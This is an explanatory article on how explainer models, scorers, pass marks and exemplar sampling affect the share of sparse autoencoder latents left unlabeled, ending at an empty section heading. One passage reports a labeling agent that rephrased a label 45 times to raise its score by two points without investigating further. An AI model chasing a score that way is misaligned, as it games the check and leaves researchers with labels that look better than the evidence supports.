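# How explainer models and scoring protocols change the share of sparse autoencoder latents left unlabeled

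## What the unlabeled share of latents measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can describe. A large SAE has millions of latents, far too many for people to read through, so researchers have another language model write a short description, or label, for each one. They then test whether the label predicts when the latent is active. The unlabeled share is the fraction of latents without a label that passes this test. It depends on both the latents and how the labels are written and tested.

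### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

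An SAE is a tool for finding such combinations. Its first layer, the encoder, takes the activations x at one token and computes a value for every latent i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The weights w_i and b_i come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, adds the latents back together to approximate the original activations:

x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

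Each d_i is latent i's fixed direction, F is the number of latents and b is a constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the f_i. The penalty keeps nearly all latents at zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of neuroscience.

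Training produces each latent as an index number and a direction, with no description in words. With a reliable label, a researcher could watch for the latent while the model runs, or change its value and know roughly what to expect. Much of the interest in labels comes from safety work, because a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or deceives its users. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code. An unlabeled latent is of little use for monitoring a model for such problems.

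Automated labeling began with neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write labels for GPT-2's neurons and then predict each neuron's activations from its label (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to OpenAI's summary, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, so more than 99% scored lower. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident of these labels. Later that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and then Bricken and colleagues applied automated scoring to SAE latents. In the second study, Claude wrote the labels and predicted activations on tokens it had not seen, and its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons.

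### One latent through the pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline that several later papers adopt. The paper illustrates the pipeline with a real latent that is active on text about going back.

In the first step of the pipeline, Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the language model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent was active. The record for this latent includes the phrases "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

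The next step is to choose exemplars, the excerpts the explainer model uses to write the label. The standard setup uses 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each, with markers around the active tokens and the activation strengths listed underneath.

The explainer, here Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reads the exemplars and writes one concise label. Its label for this latent describes the active tokens as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". Labeling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

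A second model, the scorer, then tests the label. It sees the label and a handful of new excerpts at a time, only some of which activate the latent, and answers 1 or 0 for each. The main experiments used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per latent, with the activating ones spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest. In one form of the task, called detection, the scorer judges whole excerpts. In another, called fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label.

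The last step is to compare the score with a pass mark. Suppose the scorer is right on 170 of 200 excerpts, a score of 0.85. The latent counts as labeled if the pass mark is 0.8 but unlabeled if it is 0.9, even though its label and the scorer's answers haven't changed.

### From scores to a share

Write s_i for the score of the best available label of latent i, N for the number of latents counted and t for the pass mark. The unlabeled share is

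U(t) = (number of latents with s_i < t) / N

U(t) therefore rises from 0 to 1 as the pass mark rises, and a single published percentage is one point on that curve. The quartiles of the scores give three points. Paulo and colleagues report quartiles for fuzzing, which the table presents as the pass marks that would leave a quarter, half and three quarters of each set unlabeled. The table covers SAEs and neurons from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

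| What the scorer tested | 25% unlabeled at | 50% unlabeled at | 75% unlabeled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Neurons (32 most active per token) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Randomly assigned labels | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For the larger SAE, raising the pass mark from 0.67 to 0.86 triples the unlabeled share, from 25% to 75%, while the latents, labels and scorer stay the same. The curve is steep in the middle, with each extra hundredth between 0.67 and 0.76 adding nearly three percentage points to the unlabeled share.

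The bottom two rows show that a useful pass mark has to be higher than 0.60. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, but a quarter of randomly assigned labels would still pass at 0.57, and a quarter of the latents in an untrained SAE would pass at 0.60. The scores don't determine how much higher the pass mark should be.

Researchers therefore set the threshold by convention, and the conventions differ. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is about a model of protein structure, uses a test without labels in which a judge must pick the odd one out of five excerpts, where guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The paper counts a latent as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time. Its released code also stores a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly above chance, which 80 of 141 latents (57%) still do not meet.

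Some pipelines have no pass mark. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, looks at the sentences that activate a unit most strongly, for instance the top ten, and classifies the unit as "Unlabelable" if they have no clear common thread. The unlabeled share is then the fraction of units the explainer classified this way, whereas in the pipeline above it is the fraction whose labels failed a test. A unit with a vague label would not count as unlabeled under this procedure, but might well under the earlier one.

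### What the score depends on besides the latent

Each latent's score s_i also depends on the exemplars, explainer, label format, scorer and test set, and changing any of these can change whether the latent reaches the pass mark.

The exemplars can do it alone. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that responds to food, often leftovers. When the explainer saw exemplars drawn at random from the whole range of activations, it missed the pattern and wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing. When it saw only the strongest activations it described food and leftovers, and the label scored 0.89. At any pass mark between those two values the latent is unlabeled under one sampling rule and labeled under the other. (On average the order is the reverse: exemplars from the whole range give somewhat better scores.)

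The choice of explainer also affects scores. The median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model. The format of the label can vary too. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote labels in a structured language instead of free English phrases. These labels were as accurate as ordinary descriptions, and were shorter and more consistent.

Changing the scorer changes the share of latents left unlabeled, even when the labels stay the same. When Paulo and colleagues had the smaller 8B model score the same labels, the quartiles were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.81. At a pass mark of 0.70, half of the latents are therefore left unlabeled with the 8B scorer, compared with about a third with the larger one, assuming the larger model's scores are spread evenly between the quartiles. This difference of about 17 percentage points comes from the scorer, not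 from the latents or the quality of the labels.

A label's score also depends on the form of the test. One Gemma latent has a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scores 0.90 on fuzzing, where the scorer only has to recognize the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, where the scorer has to pick out whole excerpts and the label is too vague to help. The construction of the test items also affects the score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small scorer on stored test excerpts without labels, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels, so a high score on such data is weak evidence that the label is right.

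Small tests also add noise. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, sampled 128 latents per SAE, wrote each label from 15 excerpts and tested it on 15 others. On a 15-item test, one wrong answer lowers the score by almost seven points. The score of a label that is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 3 points on a 200-item test, so many latents near the pass mark would pass or fail by chance. Sampling 128 latents also gives an unlabeled share near one half a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. *C²R* uses its scores to compare training methods, which does not require a precise share, but a reader who estimated one from those scores would have to allow for both errors.

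### Three causes of a low score

A latent can miss the pass mark because its label is poor, even when a better label exists. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, described a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" is too broad, so the scorer will accept many excerpts where the latent is inactive, while one that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow and will miss the cases after "won't". More work on the label can help. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing labels and test them with targeted prompts, which produced better labels than a single attempt did.

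The scorer may also be unable to apply a correct label. The smaller Llama scorer, a weaker model, does worse with the same labels. EleutherAI's post describes a harder case, a latent in the small language model Pythia that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks and makes words such as "her" and "she" more likely to come next. "Promotes gendered pronouns" is a true label for this latent, but to use it on a detection test, the scorer would have to work out from the preceding text when Pythia is likely to predict such a pronoun. The label would probably score badly.

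The remaining possibility is that the latent has no pattern that words can capture. It may respond to unrelated pieces of text, or it may follow a real pattern that has no short description. OpenAI's summary said that some neurons might represent concepts that people do not understand or have words for, and the same could be true of latents.

A low score can result from a failure of the latent, the explainer or the scorer, and the number alone doesn't show which. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current practice for mixing failures of the SAE with failures of the explainer. It introduces a tool in which people inspect latents alongside labels from three explainers and the results of three tests. Users attribute a low score to the explainer if the excerpts share a word form or topic that the labels leave out, and to the latent if the excerpts have nothing in common and the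 explainers disagree. They can also overrule a low score if they find that the label is accurate, which covers mistakes by the scorer. *FADE* (2025) replaces the single score with four measures, including how clear the description is and whether the latent responds to the concept described, because methods built on one measure often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions.

Without such inspection, researchers can still hold the latents fixed and improve one part of the pipeline at a time. If a latent passes with a better explainer or a better scorer, on a test that a wrong label would fail, it can be described. The share that still fails after every available improvement is an upper bound on the third cause, because some of those latents may only need a better label. If the test lets wrong labels pass, latents with no describable pattern will pass too, and the unlabeled share will be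 too low to give a reliable upper bound.

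## Which latents are counted and which examples the explainer sees

Before the explainer writes any labels, researchers choose which latents to count (the N in the formula for U(t)) and which exemplars to show it for each latent. Both choices affect the unlabeled share.

### Latents that rarely or never fire

In the standard setup of Paulo and colleagues, writing and testing a latent's label takes 140 excerpts that activate it. Many latents fire, or become active, too rarely in the sample to supply that many. In the 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of latents per layer fired no more than 200 times on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text. Half of these, or 15% of all latents, never fired.

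Most of the silent latents do respond to some text. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times. Lengthening the passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used in the SAE's training, also reduced the share that never fired from 15% to 5%.

Researchers can drop the rare latents from the count or count them as unlabeled. If r is the share of latents with too little data and u is the unlabeled share among the rest, dropping the rare latents gives an unlabeled share of u, and keeping them gives r + (1 − r)u. In the table, u is 25%, the larger SAE's unlabeled share at a fuzzing pass mark of 0.67. This value assumes that all the scored latents had enough data.

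| Latents with too little data | r | Unlabeled share if dropped | Unlabeled share if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fired on the Pile | 1% | 25% | 26% |
| Fired fewer than 200 times on the Pile | 15% | 25% | 36% |
| Never fired on RedPajama | 15% | 25% | 36% |
| Fired 200 times or fewer on RedPajama | 30% | 25% | 48% |

Keeping the rare latents counts them as failures although nobody tested them, while dropping them assumes they would pass as often as the others. The true share in the last row could be anywhere from 17.5%, if all the rare latents have good labels, to 47.5%, if none do.

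Whether rarely firing latents are counted can reverse a comparison between two SAEs. In the SAE with 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its training data. Among tested latents, the larger SAE does better at a pass mark of 0.67, with 25% unlabeled against roughly 35% for the smaller one, assuming scores are spread evenly between the quartiles. If the rare latents are counted as unlabeled, the larger SAE does worse, with about 48% unlabeled against 42%.

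Smaller text samples exclude more latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the labeling pipeline at a time, using SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Each of their text collections had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. A latent that fires 200 times in 10 million tokens would fire about six times in a sample that size. Of 300 randomly chosen Pythia latents, 258 were active at least once on the Pile, but only 143 had the ten activating excerpts the explainer was supposed to see.

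Of the 2,000 latents drawn for Apertus, 244 were active on the Pile, and 130 of those had ten excerpts. Counting all 2,000 would put the unlabeled share at 88% or more, even if the explainer labeled every active latent. This is partly because an Apertus latent had to reach an activation of 100 to count as active, so some of the excluded latents may have fired weakly.

The choice of text also changes the scores of the latents that remain. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.76 on the Pile and 0.74 on RedPajama, and concluded that active latents are about equally interpretable on both. But the lower quartile fell further, from 0.67 to 0.63. At a pass mark of 0.67, 25% of the latents are unlabeled on the Pile and about 34% on RedPajama.

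The scores of individual latents vary more than these summaries suggest. Across four text collections, including Wikipedia and computer code, the average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, but differences between latents that persisted across collections accounted for only 15% of the variance in scores. For Apertus, they accounted for 41%. Different scores on code and Wikipedia may well be correct for a latent that specializes in code. But specialization is a less likely explanation for the poor agreement that van der Ben and colleagues found between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text.

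Some studies select latents by other criteria. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which introduces a new labeling method, uses only latents that already have a label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests 100 random active latents and the 100 whose removal damages the model most. The unlabeled share in either pool would be a poor estimate of the share in the whole SAE.

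### Strong, random and evenly spread exemplars

For each counted latent, the pipeline then picks the explainer's examples from what may be thousands of activating excerpts. Top sampling takes the excerpts with the strongest activations. Random sampling draws from all activating excerpts. Quantile sampling sorts the excerpts by activation strength, divides them into groups of equal size, such as tenths, and takes the same number from each group.

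Paulo and colleagues compared the three using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. The table gives median scores, with the lower and upper quartiles for fuzzing in brackets. The last column is for embedding scoring, in which a small model ranks excerpts by their similarity to the label.

| Exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
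| Quantile | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Random and quantile sampling score almost the same, as expected, because quantile sampling with equal-sized groups gives the same mix of strong and weak exemplars that random sampling gives on average.

Top sampling produces narrower labels. In the tests, these labels were better at ruling out excerpts where the latent is inactive, but they missed more of the excerpts where it is weakly active. The tests draw evenly on the whole activation range, so weak excerpts count as much as strong ones. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI had found the same weakness in GPT-2 labels made from top examples, and explained that an explainer that sees the whole range will do better on a test that covers it. The weakness would not show if the test used only the strongest excerpts. Top sampling does better than whole-range sampling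 on embedding scoring.

Weak activations may also be worth leaving out. EleutherAI noted that they tend to be less related to what the latent represents, especially in smaller SAEs, so they can lead the explainer to an overly broad label.

If a latent needs a fuzzing score of at least 0.73 to count as labeled, half of the latents are unlabeled when the explainer sees top exemplars and about 38% when it sees quantile exemplars, although the median scores differ by only 0.04.

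### Two latents with opposite results

The appendix to Paulo and colleagues' paper describes two latents for which the sampling rule made a much larger difference, in opposite directions. The first responds to words connected with buffers. Given only the strongest exemplars, the explainer wrote a label about things that separate, shield or protect, in settings from physical barriers to data processing. Given exemplars from the whole range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one 0.74. The latent apparently responds to the letters "buff" as well as the idea of a buffer, and the strongest exemplars gave the explainer too little evidence of this.

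The other is the latent for food and leftovers, where the strongest exemplars gave the better label. That label scored 0.89 on detection. The label written from the whole range was about prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The weaker exemplars probably had markers on ordinary function words in passages about food, so the explainer described those words instead of the passages' subject.

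These gaps, of 19 and 35 points, are far too large to be sampling error. The authors chose the two latents as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such gaps are. But a small change in the median can hide large changes in individual latents, because gains for latents like the first cancel losses for latents like the second.

A pipeline could avoid choosing between the two rules by writing both labels and keeping the one with the higher score. At a detection pass mark of 0.8, this would label both of these latents, whereas either rule alone leaves one unlabeled. Across a whole SAE, only latents for which both labels fail would stay unlabeled. At a fuzzing pass mark of 0.73, labels written from top exemplars fail for 50% of latents, and labels written from random exemplars fail for about 41%. If every latent that fails with random exemplars also fails with top exemplars, keeping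 the better label would still leave about 41% unlabeled. If the failures were independent, it would leave about 20%. The real figure is probably between the two, since some latents are harder to describe than others under any rule.

Keeping the higher score also tends to overstate a label's accuracy. If two labels are each right 80% of the time and each is tested on a separate set of 200 excerpts, the higher score will average about 81.6%. The chosen label therefore needs to be retested on new excerpts, and the new score compared with the pass mark.

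Repeated runs give an idea of how much luck can affect the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash label each latent five times, each time from ten excerpts drawn at random from the latent's 100 strongest. The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws. But lasting differences between latents explained only 18% of the variance in scores for Pythia and 7% for Apertus. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

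The exemplars do not account for all of this. The five labels for a latent were usually similar. For one latent they were nearly identical, and its detection score was 0.65 every time, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test excerpts, and their detection test used only 20 of these per latent.

### How many exemplars, and how long

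Paulo and colleagues found median fuzzing scores of 0.73, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75 with 10, 20, 40 and 60 exemplars, respectively. The drop from 0.76 to 0.75 is about the size of the sampling error for a test on roughly 500 latents, so it probably means only that adding more exemplars had stopped helping.

The latents with poor labels gained most from the extra exemplars. Going from 10 to 40 exemplars raised the lower quartile of scores from 0.62 to 0.67, but the upper quartile only from 0.85 to 0.86. The unlabeled share therefore falls from about 36% to 25% at a pass mark of 0.67, but only from 75% to about 73% at a pass mark of 0.85.

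The length of the excerpts seemed to matter even less. Paulo and colleagues found no significant change in scores between excerpts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens. However, a median over hundreds of latents would hardly change if scores improved only for the few that depend on distant text. For example, if a latent is active on the answer to a question that came 100 tokens earlier, an explainer given a 32-token excerpt sees the answer but not the question. It may then describe the wording of the answers and miss what they have in common. A latent that depends on something more than 256 tokens back will not fire at all in stretches of 256 tokens.

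Longer excerpts would help with both, but they would also make the prompt much longer. Forty exemplars take up 1,280 tokens at 32 tokens each, and would take up more than 10,000 at 256 tokens each. Paulo and colleagues expected that longer excerpts would require either fewer exemplars or a much more powerful explainer, and left these latents for later work. Short excerpts were still in use in 2026. *SAEVerbalizer* shows up to 18 tokens on either side of the strongest activation, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the active token and up to 32 tokens before it.

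### Mixed, contrasting and generated exemplars

Several pipelines from 2026 combine strong and weaker exemplars, a mix that might have helped with the buffer latent and the food latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten of the strongest exemplars and five from each quarter of the range, with explainers from Qwen and Mistral. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) follows the default of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and gives Qwen3-32B the ten strongest exemplars plus five from a random draw that favors stronger activations. Kim and colleagues use 20 exemplars, five from each quarter, to avoid relying on the strongest. *SAEVerbalizer*, by contrast, uses up to 12 of the strongest.

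Researchers can also give the explainer excerpts on which the latent is inactive. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash ten activating excerpts and ten random ones for each latent. Their experiments compare ways of training SAEs, so they do not show whether the random excerpts improved the labels.

In principle, contrast should help with labels that are too broad, but random excerpts may provide little contrast. For the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a useful counterexample would contain "stop" in some other setting, and few random excerpts contain the word at all. A hard negative, chosen to resemble the activating excerpts, would be more informative. If the total number of exemplars is fixed, each inactive excerpt also replaces an activating one. However, halving the activating exemplars from 20 to 10 in Paulo and colleagues'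 runs lowered the median by only 0.01, so even a small benefit from contrast would make up for the loss.

A third approach is to have a model write the exemplars. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that matches a given direction in the model's activations, such as that of an SAE latent. The training reward is the similarity between that direction and the activations the text produces in the original model. For 89% of the SAE latents held out from training, a batch of eight generated texts made the latent fire. For 30%, the generated text activated the latent more strongly than anything in the text collection.

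An explainer that saw the generated exemplars nevertheless described latents less accurately than one that saw excerpts from real text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report that the generated texts were less varied. A likely reason for the poorer labels is that text written to produce the strongest possible activation shows little of what the latent does at weaker levels. Top sampling has the same limitation. Generated exemplars may be more useful for latents that rarely or never fire on a text collection, which might otherwise have no exemplars.

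## How the strength of the explainer model changes the result

A weak explainer may miss a pattern that a stronger one would notice in the same exemplars, so better explainers could label some of the latents that are now left unlabeled. Stronger explainers have reduced the unlabeled share, but on the most common tests, further increases in explainer strength soon stop helping.

### Small models, large models and people

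Paulo and colleagues compared labels written by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people. The table gives median scores, with the quartiles for fuzzing in brackets. The last column gives the simulation score, which is the correlation between a latent's real activations and the ones a scorer predicts token by token from the label. The unlabeled shares are again estimated by assuming that scores are evenly spread.

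| Explainer | Fuzzing | Unlabeled at a fuzzing pass mark of 0.70 | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 50% | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 33% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (0.68–0.84) | 32% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 36% | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Replacing the 8B model with the 70B model lowers the unlabeled share by about 17 percentage points. Replacing the 70B model with Claude barely lowers it further. People left 36% of latents unlabeled, but they tried only 100, so the margin of error is about nine points and their result cannot be distinguished from those of the 70B model and Claude.

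Paulo and colleagues tuned their prompts for Llama and thought Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet somewhat above open models as an explainer, but estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $8,500 with Claude and $1,300 with Llama.

The 17-point difference may not be reliable. It is the same when the 8B model scored the labels instead of writing them, and the paper gives identical medians and quartiles for fuzzing and detection in both experiments. All six figures could match by coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, and both tables are still in the latest version of the paper. If there is an error, the 17 points measure the effect of either a weak explainer or a weak scorer, and the effect of the other is unknown.

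The embedding scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on a Llama scorer. At an embedding pass mark of 0.64, labels from the 8B model leave 50% of latents unlabeled, and labels from the 70B model leave about 43%. The smaller model seems to write worse labels, but the difference on this test is about seven percentage points.

People did clearly better than the models only on simulation. The ranges around the simulation medians are 0.28 to 0.32 for Llama 70B and 0.32 to 0.39 for people. If these are quartiles, as the paper says, a pass mark of 0.32 would leave 75% of latents unlabeled with Llama's labels and 25% with human labels. But the ranges are surprisingly narrow, given that the individual latents the paper discusses have simulation scores from 0.04 to 0.73. They may instead be error bars for the median, in which case the two shares would be much closer.

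### Reasoning and experiments

One way to try to strengthen an explainer is to have it reason in writing before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. Paulo and colleagues told Llama 70B to list a few of the marked words, note what the surrounding texts had in common, form a hypothesis, and then write the label. The labels were not significantly better, and they took much more time and computing power to produce.

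This is less surprising given that the reasoning adds no evidence. If all the exemplars contain "can't", the explainer can't work out from them whether the latent also responds to "won't". It has to test the latent on text that contains "won't".

An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can run that experiment. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which GPT-5 does all the reasoning. The agent starts with the ten excerpts that activate the latent most strongly and writes four hypotheses about what the latent responds to, including at least one about what should leave it inactive. It then writes a short test text for each hypothesis, runs the text through the language model under study, and records the latent's activation.

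GPT-5 then compares the activation with what the hypothesis predicted:

- If the text activates the latent strongly, it accepts the hypothesis.
- If the match is partial, it rewrites the hypothesis and tests the new version.
- If the result contradicts the prediction, it keeps the hypothesis for the moment and tries a different text.
- If repeated tests fail, it rejects the hypothesis.

The loop runs until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a turn limit. GPT-5 then reviews the evidence, requests a few more tests if it finds gaps, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a final label. A latent that responds to two unrelated things can therefore get a label with two parts.

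One of the paper's examples is a latent in a transcoder (a close relative of the SAE) for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The ordinary label described English negative contractions that use "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

### What agents have gained

Han and colleagues tested the agent on 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in three models. They compared its labels with labels from the standard one-pass method. Both methods used GPT-5 as the explainer, so the difference between the two sets of labels comes from the agent's loop.

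Generative accuracy rose much more than predictive accuracy. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the score is the fraction that raise the latent's activation above half of its maximum in the original exemplars. Averaged over the 12 layers, this score rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Average predictive accuracy, which is a form of simulation, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71, and seven of the 12 layers gained 0.04 or less.

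The generative accuracy test resembles the agent's own loop, which also consists of writing texts and checking whether the latent fires. The test also does not measure whether a label covers everything the latent responds to. If a latent responds to both buffers and Buffy, a label that mentions only buffers could get a perfect score. The gain is good evidence that the agent's labels name real triggers, but weaker evidence that the labels are complete.

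Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent starts with a one-pass label and revises it up to four times. They rank all five labels by their average position on seven measures. One of the revisions ranked first for 64% of latents when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They interpret this as evidence that revision helps and that stronger models revise better.

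These win rates overstate the benefit of revision, because the revisions have four chances to win and the original has one. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The rates for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and Claude's is based on only 60 latents. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won nearly twice as often as expected by chance, so a typical revision was probably worse than the label it replaced. Some revisions were still improvements. For one latent, the original label was about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the texts were in informal French, and all four of its revisions ranked above the original.

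### The comparison on 27 latents

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the fall 2025 cohort of the research program SPAR, hand-checked 50 labels from the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. They then built an agent to correct the mistakes of one-pass labels. The agent could look at weak as well as strong activations, write texts meant to disprove its own hypothesis, compare pairs of texts that differed in one respect, and steer the model by raising or lowering the latent while the model wrote. It could also score a label during the investigation and try to improve it.

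One comparison used three sets of labels for 27 latents from Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two of the sets, one for each automated method, and was also the scorer. Interpretability experts wrote the third set, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents on which they scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
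| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent and the pipeline are effectively tied, with 13 wins each and averages about two points apart. The experts are far behind on detection and fuzzing but within two points of the others on embedding, which requires only that the label resemble the text. Their labels were therefore roughly on the right subject, but the scorer could not use them well.

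Paulo and colleagues found that human labels did as well as the models' on fuzzing and detection. The experts in the later study had a different goal and wrote labels that covered edge cases, drew precise boundaries and mentioned effects on the model's output. Such labels are harder for a scorer to apply, so the experts' 67.6% applies to that style of label and doesn't show that people are worse at finding patterns.

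The agent sometimes found a better label. The pipeline's label for one latent was about the preposition "on", but the agent worked out that the latent responds to nouns connected with television. The agent also spent much of its effort on raising the score. For another latent, it ran five rounds of tests and then rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. It rarely used the steering tool, because what it learned from steering didn't raise the score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like the pipeline's.

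The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, or about $51,000 to $223,000 for an SAE with 131,000 latents. Labeling the same SAE in one pass with Llama 70B would cost about $26. An agent may still be worth using on the latents that a cheap explainer fails to label, or on a small number that matter for safety.

### Frontier models and trained explainers

Results from 2026 show larger differences between explainers, though on different tests. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with labels from a model they had trained for the task.

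The trained explainer labels a latent from its direction d_i rather than from exemplars. The system adds d_i to the explainer's activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, and the explainer writes a label for whatever that word now represents. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o mini's labels. It then writes several labels for each of a new set of latents, another model writes texts from each label, and the system measures how strongly those texts activate the latent. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer the label whose texts activated the latent most strongly over a plausible label whose texts activated it less. He et al. then repeat this cycle with the improved explainer.

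The table averages their results over two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The input score measures how accurately a label describes the text that activates the latent.

| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% |
| Trained explainer | 49% | 74% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score similarly, and well above GPT-4o mini, so the strength of the explainer still matters on these tests. The trained explainer scores higher than both, although it is built from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the labels from GPT-5 and Claude were not the best possible, at least for these latents.

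A strong explainer can mislabel a latent. GPT-5 labeled one Llama latent as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text full of such verbs didn't activate it at all. The trained explainer labeled the same latent as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text written from that label produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded.

The trained explainer has an advantage on generative accuracy because its training rewarded nearly the same thing. Its labels also did better on a measure less closely related to that reward, the rate at which latents with dissimilar directions have similar labels. On 2,000 Llama latents, this collision rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for the trained explainer's. The trained explainer's labels were more specific than labels such as "technical terms related to web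 development".

*SAEVerbalizer* also trains a model to write labels directly from latents' directions. The trained model can label latents it has not seen, including latents from other SAEs. With a small added component, it also works on SAEs for other language models. Neither method needs exemplars after training, so both could in principle label latents that never fire on the text sample. Testing those labels would still require text that makes the latents fire.

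### Two explanations for the plateau

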